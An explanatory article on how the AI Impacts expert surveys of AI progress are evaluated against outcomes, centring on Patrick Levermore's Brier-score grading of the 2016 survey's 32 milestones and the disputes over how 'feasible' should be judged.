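# How expert surveys of AI progress timelines are evaluated against outcomes

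## What do surveys of AI researchers ask, and which answers can be checked?

Surveys of AI researchers collect forecasts of when machines will be able to do particular things, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, and of when they will outdo people at everything. The organisers offer the results to policymakers and other researchers as one source of evidence about how fast AI is progressing. Many of the forecast dates have now passed, so those forecasts can now be checked. To evaluate a forecast, someone has to judge whether the event happened, which forecasters call resolution, and then compare the outcome with the probability respondents gave.

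Much of the material comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a series run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace has led all four rounds (2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024), as she writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

### Who answered

The surveys went to people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. For the first round, in May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the next two rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In the summer of 2022, they contacted a random half of the authors from the same two conferences and received 738 replies (17%). In October 2023, they added four more venues, offered $50 for about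 15 minutes' work, and received 2,778 replies (15%).

The organisers collected responses for the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, they sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). They analysed 1,580 of these after removing people they had invited by mistake.

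The answers are quick judgements by AI specialists, few of whom have any training in forecasting. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opened with a warning that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and a request for people's "current best guesses". The respondents also don't mirror the whole field. In 2023, industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents. Portfolio reports that by the 2024 round, the organisers thought staff of the frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues used to select invitees. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the concern that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field.

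Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of distortion in the 2023 data and found little. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the sample. The missing company staff are a more serious concern, since they may know things that outsiders do not. The make-up of the sample matters less for scoring, because a score measures only the forecasts these respondents gave, but that score may not hold for experts in general.

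### Milestones, human-level AI and the end of jobs

Most of the checkable answers concern milestones. A milestone is a described task, usually a sentence or two long, for which respondents forecast when AI could do it. The 2016 list had 32, among them beating the best StarCraft 2 players from a video of the screen, assembling any LEGO set from its instructions, and writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade and get past plagiarism detectors. The 2022 round used the same 32. In 2023 the organisers added seven, for a total of 39:

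- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tuning an open-source language model
- finding and patching a security flaw in a widely used open-source project
- running a machine-learning study and writing it up
- replicating a published machine-learning study
- building a website that handles payments

They also kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not they thought that AI had already managed it.

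Each respondent received four milestones chosen at random from the list, which kept the survey short but reduced the number of people who considered each milestone. In 2016 that number was as low as 24, but by 2023 each milestone received around 250 estimates.

All the milestone questions depend on the definition of "feasible". A task counts as feasible when at least one of the richest labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", and respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. A product on sale that does the task would therefore show that it is feasible, but a task can also be feasible when no one has built a system to do it.

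Two further questions concern human-level AI as a whole. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to set aside tasks where being human matters in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This standard is more demanding than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which required only that a machine carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person. The second question is about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

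Respondents expected full automation of labour to come decades after HLMI, although the two look like nearly the same event, since jobs consist of tasks. In 2016 the pooled forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years and full automation a 50% chance within 122 years, and a gap of more than sixty years appeared again in 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that respondents were asked about full automation only after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing particular jobs makes the obstacles more vivid.

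### Two ways of asking when

Each question about timing came in two formats, and each respondent was randomly given one of them. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance that a task is feasible to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The formats are interchangeable for someone with a settled view, because saying that the chance reaches 50% in ten years means the same as saying that the chance at ten years is 50%.

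The medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) are inconsistent across the two question formats. Among respondents asked to name dates, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 40 years away. The other half were asked for the chance at 40 years, and their median was 30%. (The organisers had meant to ask about 50 years but typed 40 by mistake, which makes the comparison exact.) For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the median 50% date was ten years away, but the median chance at ten years was 27.5%. The discrepancy persisted in the larger 2023 survey, where more than 800 people answered in each format and the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in one and 34 in the other.

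| 2016 question | 50% date (fixed-probabilities) | Chance at ten years (fixed-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 years | 55% |
| Write a high-grade school history essay | 7 years | 25% |
| Beat the best Go players after no more practice than they had | 8.5 years | 10% |
| Compose a top-forty song | 10 years | 27.5% |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 10 years | 50% |
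| Imitate a particular artist's songs undetectably | 10 years | 60% |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 years | 65% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 years | 5% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 1% |

One objection is that the effect looks irregular from task to task. Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a 50% date of exactly ten years, so their fixed-years answer should have been 50%. Asking for chances produced a lower answer, and so a later forecast, for only seven of them. The answer was exactly 50% for five and higher for three (the speech, artist-imitation and LEGO tasks).

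The remaining milestones weaken the objection. Thirteen had a 50% date earlier than ten years, so their chance by the ten-year mark should have been above 50%. For nine of them the median chance was 50% or less, and for the other four the fixed-years answers still imply later dates when the 90% dates are included in the comparison. The fixed-years format therefore tilts answers towards later dates across the list as a whole, though the size of the tilt varies a good deal. Some of the variation is probably noise, because 24 people on a milestone means only about a dozen answers in each format, and many respondents favour round numbers such as ten years or 50%.

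### From many answers to one forecast

A published forecast summarises many people's answers, and there is more than one way to do this. The simplest is to rank the answers to each question and take the middle one, which gives the medians above. This method ignores how far away the extreme answers lie, and it summarises the two formats separately.

The headline figures in the papers come from pooling. Each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance at 5 years, 50% at 10 and 90% at 20. The analysts fit a smooth curve to those points, a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%. They then average everyone's curves year by year. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and so on are the individual chances that the event has happened by year t, the pooled chance among n respondents is

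F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n,

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Because this averages probabilities, confident people pull the result in a way that they cannot pull a median. If three respondents give a task chances of 10%, 40% and 90% by some year, the median is 40% and the pooled figure about 47%. Averaging probabilities also copes with people who answer "never". The analysts of the 2023 round entered such answers as 100 million years, which would wreck an average of dates but only holds the pooled curve down a little.

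Pooling also merges the two formats. In 2017 Grace and colleagues explained that they averaged over both because the forecasting literature gave no clear guidance on which is more accurate. That was reasonable, but it affects the results. By the pooled method, respondents gave 20 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached within ten years. Counting from the same survey's medians instead gives 28 milestones in the fixed-probabilities format and 16 in the fixed-years format.

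The 50% date for full automation of labour likewise changes from 90 years away (the median in the fixed-probabilities format) to 122 years away when answers are pooled. Rounding adds smaller discrepancies. Grace and colleagues give the 2016 survey's date for full automation as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another, and the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2060 where Portfolio has 2059. In December 2024 AI Impacts announced Tom Adamczewski's new analysis of the 2023 answers. The analysis, described in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, uses changed methods, and its open code lets anyone try other choices.

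Differences of this size may not matter much for learning roughly what researchers think, but they matter more for scoring forecasts. In 2016, the typical respondent put the chance of AI writing a top-forty song by 2026 at either one in two or little better than one in four, depending on the question format. The same outcome would give those two forecasts quite different scores.

### Which answers are due

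The 2016 respondents answered in May and June of that year, so the probabilities they gave for reaching each of the 32 milestones within ten years can be checked now that mid-2026 has passed. Grace and colleagues anticipated this use in 2017, writing that the near-term milestones would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are. One missed date proves little, because if respondents judge a set of milestones well and give each a 50% chance, about half should miss the deadline. Judging whether the forecasts ran early or late requires looking at all the milestones together.

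The later rounds can be only partly checked so far. Their ten-year answers run to 2032, 2033 and 2034, and the twenty- and fifty-year answers from 2016 run to 2036 and 2066. Some forecasts have closer deadlines. In 2023, respondents gave several milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2028, including the payment website and the fine-tuning of a language model. Before a deadline, a task can be scored as done but not as missed, so counting only the settled cases overstates how often tasks are done on time.

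Forecasts of HLMI and full automation of labour may never resolve cleanly. Their 50% dates are mostly decades away, no test covers "every task", and employment statistics could not settle the matter because the definitions concern feasibility. Several milestones are also hard to judge, though less so. An AI phone-banking service has to work without annoying customers more than human staff do, and an explanation of a game-playing program's moves has to feel complete to a layman. The Putnam contest is easier to judge because its papers are marked, but the forecast was about what a well-funded lab could have achieved with a year's effort, so it can't be checked directly if no lab makes that effort.

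## How accurate was the 2016 survey when it was first scored?

In March 2023, Patrick Levermore of the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged which of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones AI had reached, and scored the forecasts against those judgements. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job". They were about right on how many milestones AI would reach, but much less accurate about which ones. Someone who had given all 32 the same chance would have scored almost as well.

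Levermore warns that he wrote the post quickly and without Rethink Priorities' usual checking. But he published the median dates and his verdict for every milestone, so anyone can recalculate the score. Figures marked "own calculation" are based on his table but are not his.

### Ten milestones reached, about nine expected

Levermore used only the median dates from the fixed-probabilities format, because the earliest fixed-years deadline, at ten years, had not yet arrived.

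About six and a half years had passed since the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a lab a year for the work, so he set the cut-off at 5.5 years and looked at which milestones the experts had expected to be feasible by then. He counted a milestone as reached only if a developer had shown it publicly. This is stricter than the survey's definition, and he acknowledges that it probably makes his count too low.

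On this basis AI had reached ten milestones and missed 22. Levermore was 90% confident that the true number lay between 7 and 15.

The number that the experts expected is the sum of their probabilities. (If someone gives ten tasks a 30% chance each, they expect about three to happen.) Levermore estimated each milestone's chance at 5.5 years by eye, sorted the milestones into groups, and added them up:

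4 × 5% + 14 × 15% + 6 × 30% + 5 × 55% + 2 × 80% + 1 × 90% = 9.35

His figure of about nine comes from that. Drawing straight lines between the experts' dates instead of judging by eye gives 9.2 (own calculation).

The close match between nine and ten depends partly on how he summarised the answers. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had already checked the same survey against events up to 1 January 2022, also about 5.5 years after the respondents answered. They calculated that the respondents expected only 3.92 milestones by then, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 7, and counted two as reached. The difference between the forecast and the outcome was not statistically significant, but the interval was so wide that the test could have ruled out few outcomes.

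Zhang and colleagues' expected number is so much lower mainly because they combined the answers differently. They fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and took the median of the curves' parameters, which produced later dates than Levermore's medians. For poker, their method puts the 50% date in mid-2021, while Levermore's table puts it three years after the survey, in mid-2019. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at Texas hold 'em in July 2019, so the same respondents look almost exactly right in Levermore's table but two years too cautious in Zhang and colleagues' analysis. For beating professionals at every Atari game, the 50% date is 2026 in Levermore's table and late 2033 in Zhang and colleagues' analysis.

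Some of this gap probably arises because Levermore left out the fixed-years answers, which tend to imply later dates. The two counts also differ on which milestones had been reached. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as reached in 2020, when DeepMind published its Agent57 system, but Levermore did not.

### Turning dates into a score

A correct total does not show that the experts gave the highest chances to the right milestones. The Brier score checks each forecast separately. Metaculus, a forecasting website, defines it as the mean squared error of a forecast. For n milestones, with forecast probabilities p₁ to pₙ and outcomes o₁ to oₙ (1 if AI reached the milestone, 0 if it did not),

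Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n.

The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A milestone with a 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the sum if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast adds 0.25 either way. Because the gaps are squared, one confident miss at 10% or 90% adds more to the sum than three 50% forecasts.

To use the formula, Levermore needed a single probability for each milestone at 5.5 years, and the experts had given dates. He rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed. For writing Python code, the experts gave a 10% chance at 3 years and a 50% chance at 10 years, so he recorded 10%. A straight line between those two points gives a good deal more:

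10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 24%

Four milestones had not yet reached even their 10% date, and he rounded those up to 10%.

The table shows the 14 milestones that most affect the result. They are the eight with at least an even forecast chance of being reached by the cut-off, and the six that AI reached despite a recorded forecast of 10%.

| Milestone | Years to 10%, 50% and 90% | Forecast Levermore scored | Straight-line forecast (own calculation) | Reached by February 2023? |
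|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 1, 3, 5.5 | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2, 4.5, 6.5 | 50% | 70% | Yes |
| Sort much longer lists than those in training | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | Yes |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 3, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | Yes |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2, 4, 6 | 50% | 80% | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | No |
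| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' training | 2, 5, 10 | 50% | 54% | No |
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 50% | 50% | No |
| Write Python code for algorithms such as quicksort | 3, 10, 20 | 10% | 24% | Yes |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 4, 10, 17.5 | 10% | 20% | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 5, 10, 15 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
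| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 5, 10, 20 | 10% | 14% | Yes |

The other 18 milestones all had a recorded forecast of 10%, and AI reached none of them. That makes 24 forecasts at 10% (six reached), seven at 50% (three reached) and one at 90% (reached). The sum is then

(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 = 0.2125,

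which matches the 0.21 that Levermore reports (own calculation).

Six successes that the experts had thought unlikely account for 4.86 of the 6.80 points they lost, or about 70%. Each of the seven forecasts at 50% would have added the same amount whether AI succeeded or failed, so the failures at StarCraft, Angry Birds, Atari and laundry had no effect on the score.

### What one changed verdict does

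If someone changes a verdict from "no" to "yes" on a milestone with forecast p, its contribution to the sum goes from p² to (1 − p)². The difference is 1 − 2p, so the score changes by

(1 − 2p) / 32.

This makes the score worse by 0.025 for a forecast of 10%, makes no difference for a forecast of 50%, and improves the score by 0.025 for a forecast of 90% (own calculations).

Levermore first gave the experts a score of 0.19. Two days after publishing, he changed two verdicts because a reader had questioned some of them. StarCraft went from "yes" to "no", and the explanation of game moves went from "no" to "yes". The number of "yes" verdicts stayed at ten, but the score rose to 0.21. Under the formula, the StarCraft change had no effect because the forecast was 50%. The forecast for explaining game moves was 10%, so changing that verdict raised the score from 0.1875 to 0.2125 (own calculation).

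The version on AI Impacts' website gives the corrected score, but the version on the group's blog, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), still gives 0.19. That lower figure depends on two verdicts that Levermore has since reversed.

Readers also disputed his "no" for writing a high-school history essay, another milestone with a recorded forecast of 10%. He correctly calculated that a "yes" would raise the experts' score to 0.24. He kept the "no" because the chatbot that had persuaded him came out after his cut-off.

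Levermore counted 10 milestones as achieved but gave a range of 7 to 15. If every milestone whose outcome changed had a 10% forecast, the score could be as good as 0.14 or as bad as 0.34 (own calculations). At 0.34, the experts would have done slightly worse than someone choosing probabilities at random. What AI had achieved is therefore too uncertain for the score's second decimal place to mean much.

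### Earlier, later and shuffled dates

No other group had forecast the same milestones in 2016, so Levermore compared the experts' forecasts with two altered versions, one with all the dates moved later by a factor of 1.5 and one with them moved earlier by the same factor. Both versions scored worse than the real forecasts.

Those comparison scores can't be reproduced exactly from his published table. Applying his rounding rule to the altered dates gives smaller differences, as does using straight lines.

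| Dates | Levermore's corrected scores | His rule applied to his table (own calculation) | Straight lines (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The corrected copy on AI Impacts' website gives the score for later dates as 0.26 in its summary and 0.27 further down. Perhaps his calculation included a step that the post doesn't describe. The direction is the same in every column, so his conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

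Moving the experts' dates in either direction would have made their forecasts worse for several milestones. With dates 1.5 times later, they would have given only a 10% chance to sorting unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists and answering factual questions, all of which AI managed. With dates 1.5 times sooner, they would have given a 50% chance to translation, phone banking, recognising an object from one labelled picture and writing a history essay, and a 90% chance to Angry Birds. Levermore counted none of these as reached.

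Levermore took this as a reason to lean slightly towards the experts' forecasts on questions that are still open, and away from forecasts more than 1.5 times sooner or later. The evidence is too weak to support that, because under his own scoring rule, moving every date 1.5 times later worsens the experts' score by 0.03, and reversing a single verdict can worsen it by 0.025. The result is some evidence against a large overall bias in the near-term dates, but it can't distinguish the experts' forecasts from ones that put everything 20% later.

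Levermore also tested whether the experts had matched the right dates to the right milestones. He shuffled the forecasts so that each milestone received the dates the experts had given for another milestone, and got a score of 0.31. That seems much worse than the real forecasts' score, and he took it as a sign that the experts had a general sense of which areas would move fastest. But 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle, which scored worse than the average of 0.27 over all possible shuffles (own calculation).

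With the corrected verdicts, a random shuffle does at least as well as the experts about one time in nine (own calculation). This suggests that the experts could tell which milestones would come first, but most researchers would not treat it as firm evidence. With the original verdicts, the figure was about one in 36, which would have looked much more convincing. The difference comes entirely from Levermore's two changed verdicts.

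### Does 0.21 count as a good score?

Levermore's post gives two baselines for judging the survey's score. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random between 0% and 100% scores 0.33 on average. His readers disagreed about the right comparison.

One reader objected that chance would also score 0.25, whether someone always answered 50% or flipped a coin between 0% and 100%. By that standard, the experts had barely beaten chance, and the versions with altered dates had done worse than chance. Levermore replied that the coin flip scores 0.5. Since the experts had to work with 10%, 50% and 90%, he thought the fairest version of chance was picking among those three at random, which scores 0.36, and the reader conceded.

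Levermore's arithmetic is right, but the reader's benchmark is more useful. People who know nothing about AI can score 0.25 by answering 50% every time instead of guessing at random, so a forecaster should at least be able to beat that.

Even 0.25 is fairly easy to beat here, because answering 50% throughout amounts to expecting 16 milestones. A harder test is a constant forecast that expects the same total as the experts. Levermore put that total at nine out of 32, so the constant forecast gives every milestone a chance of 9/32, or about 28%. Its score is

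[10 × (1 − 0.281)² + 22 × 0.281²] / 32 ≈ 0.216 (own calculation).

The experts' score of 0.2125 is better than the constant forecast's by about 0.003. Changing one "no" to "yes" on a milestone with a 10% forecast would put the constant forecast ahead, because it would worsen the experts' score by 0.025 and the constant forecast's by only 0.014 (own calculation).

Levermore's rounding made little difference to the experts' score, because its effects nearly cancel across the 32 milestones. He says that rounding down unfairly penalises the experts, and he estimates that his shortcuts made their score 5–10% worse. But replacing his rounded figures with the straight-line forecasts gives a score of 0.216, slightly worse than before and level with the constant forecast (own calculation). Rounding down hurt the experts on milestones that were met, such as Python, where it lowered their forecast from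 24% to 10%, but it helped them on milestones that were missed, such as Angry Birds, where it lowered their forecast from 80% to 50%.

Rounding distorts the total. The forecasts Levermore scored add up to only 6.8 milestones, compared with about nine by his estimate, so they make the experts look more cautious than they were. Using a smooth curve instead of straight lines would change the figures a little, but it is unlikely to make the experts' forecasts clearly more accurate than the constant forecast.

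However, the constant forecast takes its 28% from the experts' answers, and without them, someone in 2016 would have had to guess the overall pace of progress. Giving every milestone a 10% chance would have scored 0.26, and giving every milestone no chance would have scored 0.31 (own calculations). The experts did better than both because they had a reasonable idea of how much AI would achieve in about six years, but their answers added very little information about which milestones it would achieve.

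Brundage (2018) described a similar score less favorably. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, he reported a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions about AI and called it "slightly better than chance but not great". His questions were different, and some sets of questions are harder than others, so we can't tell from the two scores who was the better forecaster.

### Timing and choice of milestones

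In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the same 32 milestones separately and was at first more impressed than Levermore. He counted 11 as reached, the same ten plus the history essay. He compared each 50% date with the year AI reached the milestone, rather than using a Brier score. If the dates are good, about as many should be too early as too late. He reported six of each and judged the forecasts "just right" overall, though the answers to the 2022 survey later made him doubt that the result reflected skill.

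His comparison includes forecasts that were not yet due. All six milestones that arrived sooner than expected had a 50% date of 2026, so in 2023 none could have counted as late. His table also lists at least seven milestones that AI did not reach by their 50% date, including those it had still not reached.

The fairer test uses only the milestones whose 50% date had passed by Levermore's cut-off. These were the first eight in the table above, and AI had reached four of them. That is a respectable result, but the test is weak, because eight forecasts of 50% will produce between two and six successes more than 90% of the time (own calculation).

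The errors varied by type of task. All four of the failures among those eight involve games or handling objects. Of the six successes that the experts had thought unlikely, five involve language or code, and the sixth is the video task. Levermore also wrote that text generation and coding had moved faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics had moved more slowly. These opposite errors offset each other when the milestones are added up, so the experts were close on the total despite doing little better than a constant forecast on the individual tasks. Some of the shortfall in games may reflect a lack of interest, since labs had little reason to build an Angry Birds champion.

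## How do the feasibility rule and the deadline change a verdict?

The survey asked what a rich lab could do within a year, whether or not it wanted to. The lack of a program that beat the best human Angry Birds players therefore counts against the experts only if labs were unable to build one. If no leading lab tried, the experts could still have been right.

Whether something was feasible is harder to judge than whether it has happened. One good demonstration is enough to prove feasibility. Without one, a "no" still requires an argument that the labs would have failed if they had tried, which nobody can observe directly.

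### Three readings of "feasible"

Suppose an expert says that a task will be feasible by the start of 2022. A judge could check this in at least three ways:

- By the date: the expert is right if a developer has shown the task publicly by the start of 2022.
- With an extra year: the expert is right if a developer has shown it publicly by the start of 2023, because a lab that began work at the start of 2022 might have needed most of a year.
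- Buildable: the expert is right if a leading lab could have built it within a year of the start of 2022, whether or not any lab did.

Levermore used the extra-year reading. The buildable reading is closest to the survey's wording, and Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, used it in *Atari early*. DeepMind had announced in 2020 that its Agent57 system had beaten the human baseline on 57 Atari games, but the milestone covered "all Atari games", of which there are hundreds. Grace reasoned that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 more or less at random from a list of eligible games, so a system that could play them could probably learn the others too. She concluded that a rich lab could develop AI for every game on the Atari 2600 console within a year, and that the task was more likely than not feasible.

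Grace's verdict assumes that the 57 games are typical, that the remaining work would fit into a year, and that respondents meant one console, not every machine Atari made. These assumptions are all plausible, and Grace hedged accordingly. But a judge who wants to see a public demonstration on every game can still say no, as Levermore did three years later.

### Why Levermore judged 5.5 years of forecasts

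Under the extra-year reading, the latest forecasts that Levermore could judge in February 2023 were those for 5.5 years after the survey:

6.5 years elapsed − 1 year to build = 5.5 years of forecasts

These figures are approximate. Grace and colleagues collected the answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the true gap was between 6.6 and 6.8 years. The difference does not affect the score, because none of the experts' median dates falls between 5.5 and 5.8 years.

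Subtracting the year has an effect because three dates fall between 5.5 and 6.5 years: the 50% date for phone banking (6 years), the 90% date for Angry Birds (6 years) and the 90% date for grouping unfamiliar objects (6.5 years). A judge who used the by-the-date reading in February 2023 would include all three. The experts' Brier score would then worsen from 0.21 to 0.23, mainly because the experts would have given Angry Birds a 90% chance.

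The judge could also apply the by-the-date reading by keeping the 5.5-year forecasts and ignoring everything after early 2022. At least two of Levermore's "yes" verdicts would then become "no". His verdict on transcription relied on Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in September 2022, and his verdict on explaining game moves relied on ChatGPT, which came out that November. He had recorded the experts' forecast as 10% for each task, so their score would improve.

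| Forecasts judged | Events counted | Experts' score (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5.5 years | Up to early 2022 | 0.16 or better |
| First 5.5 years | Up to February 2023 (Levermore's choice) | 0.21 |
| First 6.5 years | Up to February 2023 | 0.23 |

One objection to Levermore's conversion is that it assumes a lab starts work as soon as a task becomes feasible. That is reasonable for transcription, which several companies wanted to improve anyway, but much less so for Angry Birds, because even five extra years make no difference if nobody at a leading lab is interested.

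Respondents also may not have had an extra year in mind. Someone who answered "five years" for StarCraft could have meant that a lab would be able to start a successful project in five years, or that a winning program would exist by then. Grace and colleagues, who organised the survey, blur this distinction in the abstract of their 2017 paper, where they write that researchers predict AI "will outperform humans" at translation by 2024 and at high-school essays by 2026. If respondents understood the question the same way, the by-the-date reading is closer to what they meant, even though it departs from the definition on the questionnaire.

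Successes that come late in the extra year are also hard to judge. ChatGPT, for example, may have depended on advances that nobody had made by early 2022. It is unclear whether the survey's definition allows a lab to use other people's progress during its year of work, or only what was known at the start.

### Three disputed tasks

The table applies the three readings to Angry Birds, StarCraft and the explanation of game moves, using the wording in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting*. The last column is the least certain because it describes projects that no lab is known to have attempted in that form.

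| Survey wording | Shown by early 2022? | Shown by February 2023? | Buildable within a year of February 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | No | No | Perhaps |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", when "given a video of the screen" | No | No | Probably, if the program may act faster than a person |
| "For any computer game that can be played well by a machine", to "explain the machine's choice of moves" so that the result "feels concise and complete to a layman" | Probably not | Yes for Levermore, but open to dispute | Probably |

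#### Angry Birds

In Angry Birds, the player uses a slingshot to fire birds at pigs sheltering in block towers. The survey question mentions an annual contest for Angry Birds programs, which researchers have held since 2012. *The 2017 AIBIRDS Competition* (Stephenson, Renz and colleagues, 2018) describes a round with ten programs from teams across 12 countries. Each program saw only screenshots of the game and had 30 minutes to solve eight new levels. The best four then played four more levels against attendees of the host conference.

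*Hi-Phy* (2021), a paper that introduces a test of physical reasoning, reports that no program had outperformed humans since 2013, which the organisers had checked after every competition. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!*, about the team that won in 2019, also said that beating human champions would "still take some time". The survey's standard is higher than the contest's, because the contest's human players are conference visitors, who are not necessarily the best in the world.

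These failures settle the two readings that require a demonstration, but they are weak evidence about what a leading lab could do. The entrants included teams from the Czech Technical University and a French engineering school, which did not have DeepMind's resources. The programs had also been catching up with human players. Stephenson and colleagues report that half of the human players beat the best program in 2013 and a third did in 2014, while the winning program ranked in the top eighth in 2015 and 2016.

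The game also looks well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, because the controls are simple and every shot has a clear result. The main reason for doubt is that a program has no exact figures for the blocks' weight or friction, so it can't reliably predict what a shot will do. In 2017 the programs did worse on levels that needed more creative reasoning. According to the contest's website, as quoted in an undated blog post, *Angry AI Birds*, no program based on deep learning had reached the semi-final.

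A reader asked Levermore how many of the missed tasks labs could have managed if they had tried. He considered Angry Birds, laundry, the 20-minute Atari task and learning Go from few games, and estimated a 40–50% chance that labs would have achieved two of the four. He had spent less than 15 minutes on the question and gave his answer little weight. Given DeepMind's success at Atari, it seems reasonable to judge that labs could have managed Angry Birds, but the opposite judgment also seems reasonable.

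The choice matters for the score. A judge who asks what a lab could build from February 2023 onwards doesn't have to wait a year to see the result, so all 6.5 years of forecasts count. The experts' 90% date for Angry Birds was six years, which makes their forecast 90%. Changing the verdict from "no" to "yes" then changes the score by

(1 − 2 × 0.9) / 32 = −0.025,

which takes it from 0.230 to 0.205 (own calculation). At the 50% forecast that Levermore scored, the same change would have no effect.

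The buildable reading can count against the experts. They gave only a 10% chance that AI would beat professionals at every Atari game, so a judge who also accepted Grace's verdict on that task would add the 0.025 back.

#### StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar came closer to meeting its milestone than any Angry Birds program did. It beat the professional player MaNa, and a later version outranked 99.8% of human players, but it did not beat the very best. Grace wrote in *Atari early* that AI seemed close on StarCraft but that, as far as she knew, no result had resolved the prediction exactly as stated.

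Whether AlphaStar's record was good enough depends partly on who "the best human players" are. When Levermore changed his verdict to "no", he acknowledged that AlphaStar had already won more than half of its games against professionals, but he decided that the phrase should mean the very top players.

The conditions of play matter just as much. The survey required a program to play from a video of the screen, but AlphaStar received information from the game in another form. That can be a large advantage if it lets a program follow the whole map at once, since a human player sees only one part in detail at a time. DeepMind also limited how many actions AlphaStar could take per minute, which the survey does not require, because winning by clicking faster than any person is little evidence of strategic skill.

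One of Levermore's readers combined these points to argue for "yes". A lab could remove the speed limit and train a second program to convert the screen image into the information AlphaStar needed. Both steps look possible within a year, so the argument is fairly strong on the buildable reading. It is weaker if respondents assumed the machine had to play at roughly human speed, as many may have. Only 24 people considered this milestone, and the published answers do not show how they interpreted it.

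#### Explaining game moves

Levermore reconsidered this milestone after a reader told him about a partial game of chess in which ChatGPT had explained all its moves, though it later began making impossible ones. He played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found its explanations good. He also asked it to imagine watching ten seconds of Agent57 playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, and it gave a clear account of the scene. He was "just about convinced" and changed the verdict to "yes".

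His tests do not match the survey's wording very well. The task covers any computer game a machine plays well, and he tried very few. In the Atari test, ChatGPT described moves it had made up, so there was no real choice to explain. Grace and colleagues also label the milestone "Explain Own Actions in Games", which suggests that the program playing the game should do the explaining, although the full description refers only to "the machine's choice of moves".

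However, the survey set a low standard in one respect, because an explanation can satisfy a layman without giving the real reasons for a move. ChatGPT was good at producing such explanations. A lab could probably have met the milestone within a year by connecting a language model to a range of game-playing programs, so Levermore's "yes" is easier to defend on the buildable reading than on his own reading.

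### GPT-4 and the cut-off

OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, a few weeks after Levermore's cut-off. He said he thought GPT-4 met the criteria for the history-essay milestone, and he accepted that counting it would be reasonable because OpenAI seemed to have finished developing the model's abilities by February. He did not count it because that would have broken his own rule and he did not plan to spend the time on it, though he expected to update the post in about a year.

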